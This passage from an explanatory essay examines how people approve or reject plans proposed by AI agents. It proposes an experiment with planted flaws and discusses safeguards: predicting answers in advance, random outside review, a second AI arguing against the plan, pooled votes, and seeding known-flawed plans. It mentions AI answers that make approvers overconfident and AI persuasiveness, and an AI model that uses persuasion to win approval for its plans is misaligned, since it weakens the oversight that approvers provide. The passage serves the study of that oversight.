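Finally, the AI's plan may be better than anything the approver could produce. When He and colleagues let people edit an agent's plans, the edits made correct plans worse. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, copying the AI would have beaten every group's average. An approver who rejects plans also loses some good ones. In the invented example, the approver blocks 6 bad plans and 8 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad plan loses at least a third more than a good plan gains. Suppose a better AI proposes only 5 bad plans in 100, and the approver still rejects 30 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones. The approver then blocks 1.5 bad plans and 9.5 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad plan loses more than six times what a good one gains. With an AI that good, unfounded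 confidence in its plans does little harm unless the rare bad plan is disastrous.

### An experiment with planted flaws

An experimenter could test the predictions by asking people to approve or reject plans written by an AI, half of which contain a planted flaw. One group would read a fixed summary of each plan. A second group would read the summary and also put their own what-if queries to the AI. Each person in a third group would read the summary and a transcript of the queries and answers from a different member of the second group.

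The transcript group separates the effect of information from the effect of involvement, as a printout of the queries would for a second shop owner. A reader and the matching questioner see exactly the same answers, but only the questioner thought of the questions and typed them. These results would be the most informative:

| Confidence | Flaws caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners surer than readers | Same in all groups | Involvement makes people too sure |
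| Questioners and readers equally sure, and surer than the summary group | Same in all groups | Reassuring answers make people too sure |
| Questioners and readers surer than the summary group | More than in the summary group | The answers help, and at least some of the confidence is deserved |

The separation isn't perfect, because questioners can ask about their own doubts while readers get answers to someone else's questions. If questioners catch more flaws, it may be because the questions fit their own doubts better. The experimenter could check this by having everyone write down their main doubts about the plan at the start.

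Khan and colleagues ran a similar comparison. Some judges questioned the AI themselves, and others read a transcript in which another AI had asked the questions. The two groups did not differ significantly. This hints that asking the questions oneself adds little, but there were only 21 judges, all selected and trained, and the questions in the transcripts did not come from a person.

The planted flaws should be of three kinds. A single question could expose the first kind, such as a supplier that can't deliver in time. The second should appear only when two assumptions fail together, and the third should depend on facts the AI doesn't have. If the predictions are right, queries will help a lot with the first kind, a little with the second, and not at all with the third.

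The experimenter should record each decision, how long it took, and the person's estimate of the chance that the plan will work. People should also be able to spend part of their bonus on an outside review, to test whether what-if queries reduce demand for one. Trust ratings are not a good substitute for any of these measures. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI. People noticed the AI's mistakes better when it showed them similar meals, but they preferred and trusted it more when it listed the ingredients.

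The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the experimenter wants to be able to detect. Suppose people with only the summary reject 30 percent of flawed plans, as in the invented example, and that queries might raise this to 40 percent. If everyone judged one flawed plan, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take about 356 people per group. Giving each person eight plans, four of them flawed, reduces the number, though not to a quarter, because a cautious person tends to be cautious about all of them. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, each group needs

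356 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 4 = 142 people

The experimenter will compare the transcript group with both of the others, so the test must also be stricter. This raises the number to about 173 people per group, or roughly 520 in all. That would be enough to detect a five-point difference in average confidence on a 100-point scale, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Detecting a rise in rejections from 30 to only 35 percent would take about 2,000 people.

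These figures don't account for differences between the plans. In the coding experiment, people fixed one hidden flaw 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent. With only eight plans, the result could depend on which flaws the experimenter planted, so it would be better to draw each person's eight plans from a much larger set.

### Safeguards for approvers

Approvers could write down the answer they expect to each what-if query before they see the actual one. An approver who expects a late opening to cost two weeks of sales, but learns it would cost nothing, has a reason to ask why and will then hear about the lease. If every answer matches the approver's prediction, the queries have added little and shouldn't make the approver much more confident.

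None of these experiments tested this safeguard. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the loan judges also decided first, and they still accepted most of the AI's bad advice when an interface let them explore its reasons. Writing something down may not be enough unless approvers also have to explain any mismatch. In Sieck and Arkes's experiments, a graph of people's accuracy helped only when they had to answer questions about it.

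A company can also stop outside reviews from depending on how sure the approver feels. In the invented example, if the colleague reviewed a random 40 percent of accepted plans, the company would carry out 11.2 bad plans on average, however queries affected the approver's confidence. Reviewing the plans that would do the most damage if they failed would be better still. The right amount of review isn't obvious from an AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

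Another possibility is to have a second AI argue against the plan. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right 88 percent of the time after a debate between two AIs and 78 percent after consulting one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent with a debate and went from 51 to 49 percent with a single adviser. (The debate group began below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so part of its gain could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief and guessing.)

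The second AI would look for a combination of events that would make the plan fail. In the invented example, it could try all 66 pairs of assumptions, which few approvers would have the patience to do. It would be less useful if it shared the first AI's mistakes, or if the plan depended on a false assumption that was not on the list.

Two or three approvers could also decide separately and then combine their votes. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual judgments after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

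Shorter answers might make an AI less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than coached elite debaters. But the limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and an approver may need some of the claims left out. A sensible compromise is a short answer that names the assumptions it depends on, such as "No loss of sales, provided the landlord extends the lease."

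To give approvers the feedback they normally miss, a company could mix plans with known flaws in with the real ones and tell approvers afterward which flawed plans they had accepted. It could also test some rejected plans on a small scale, where failure would do little harm. The approver in the invented example might then discover that more than half of the rejected plans worked.
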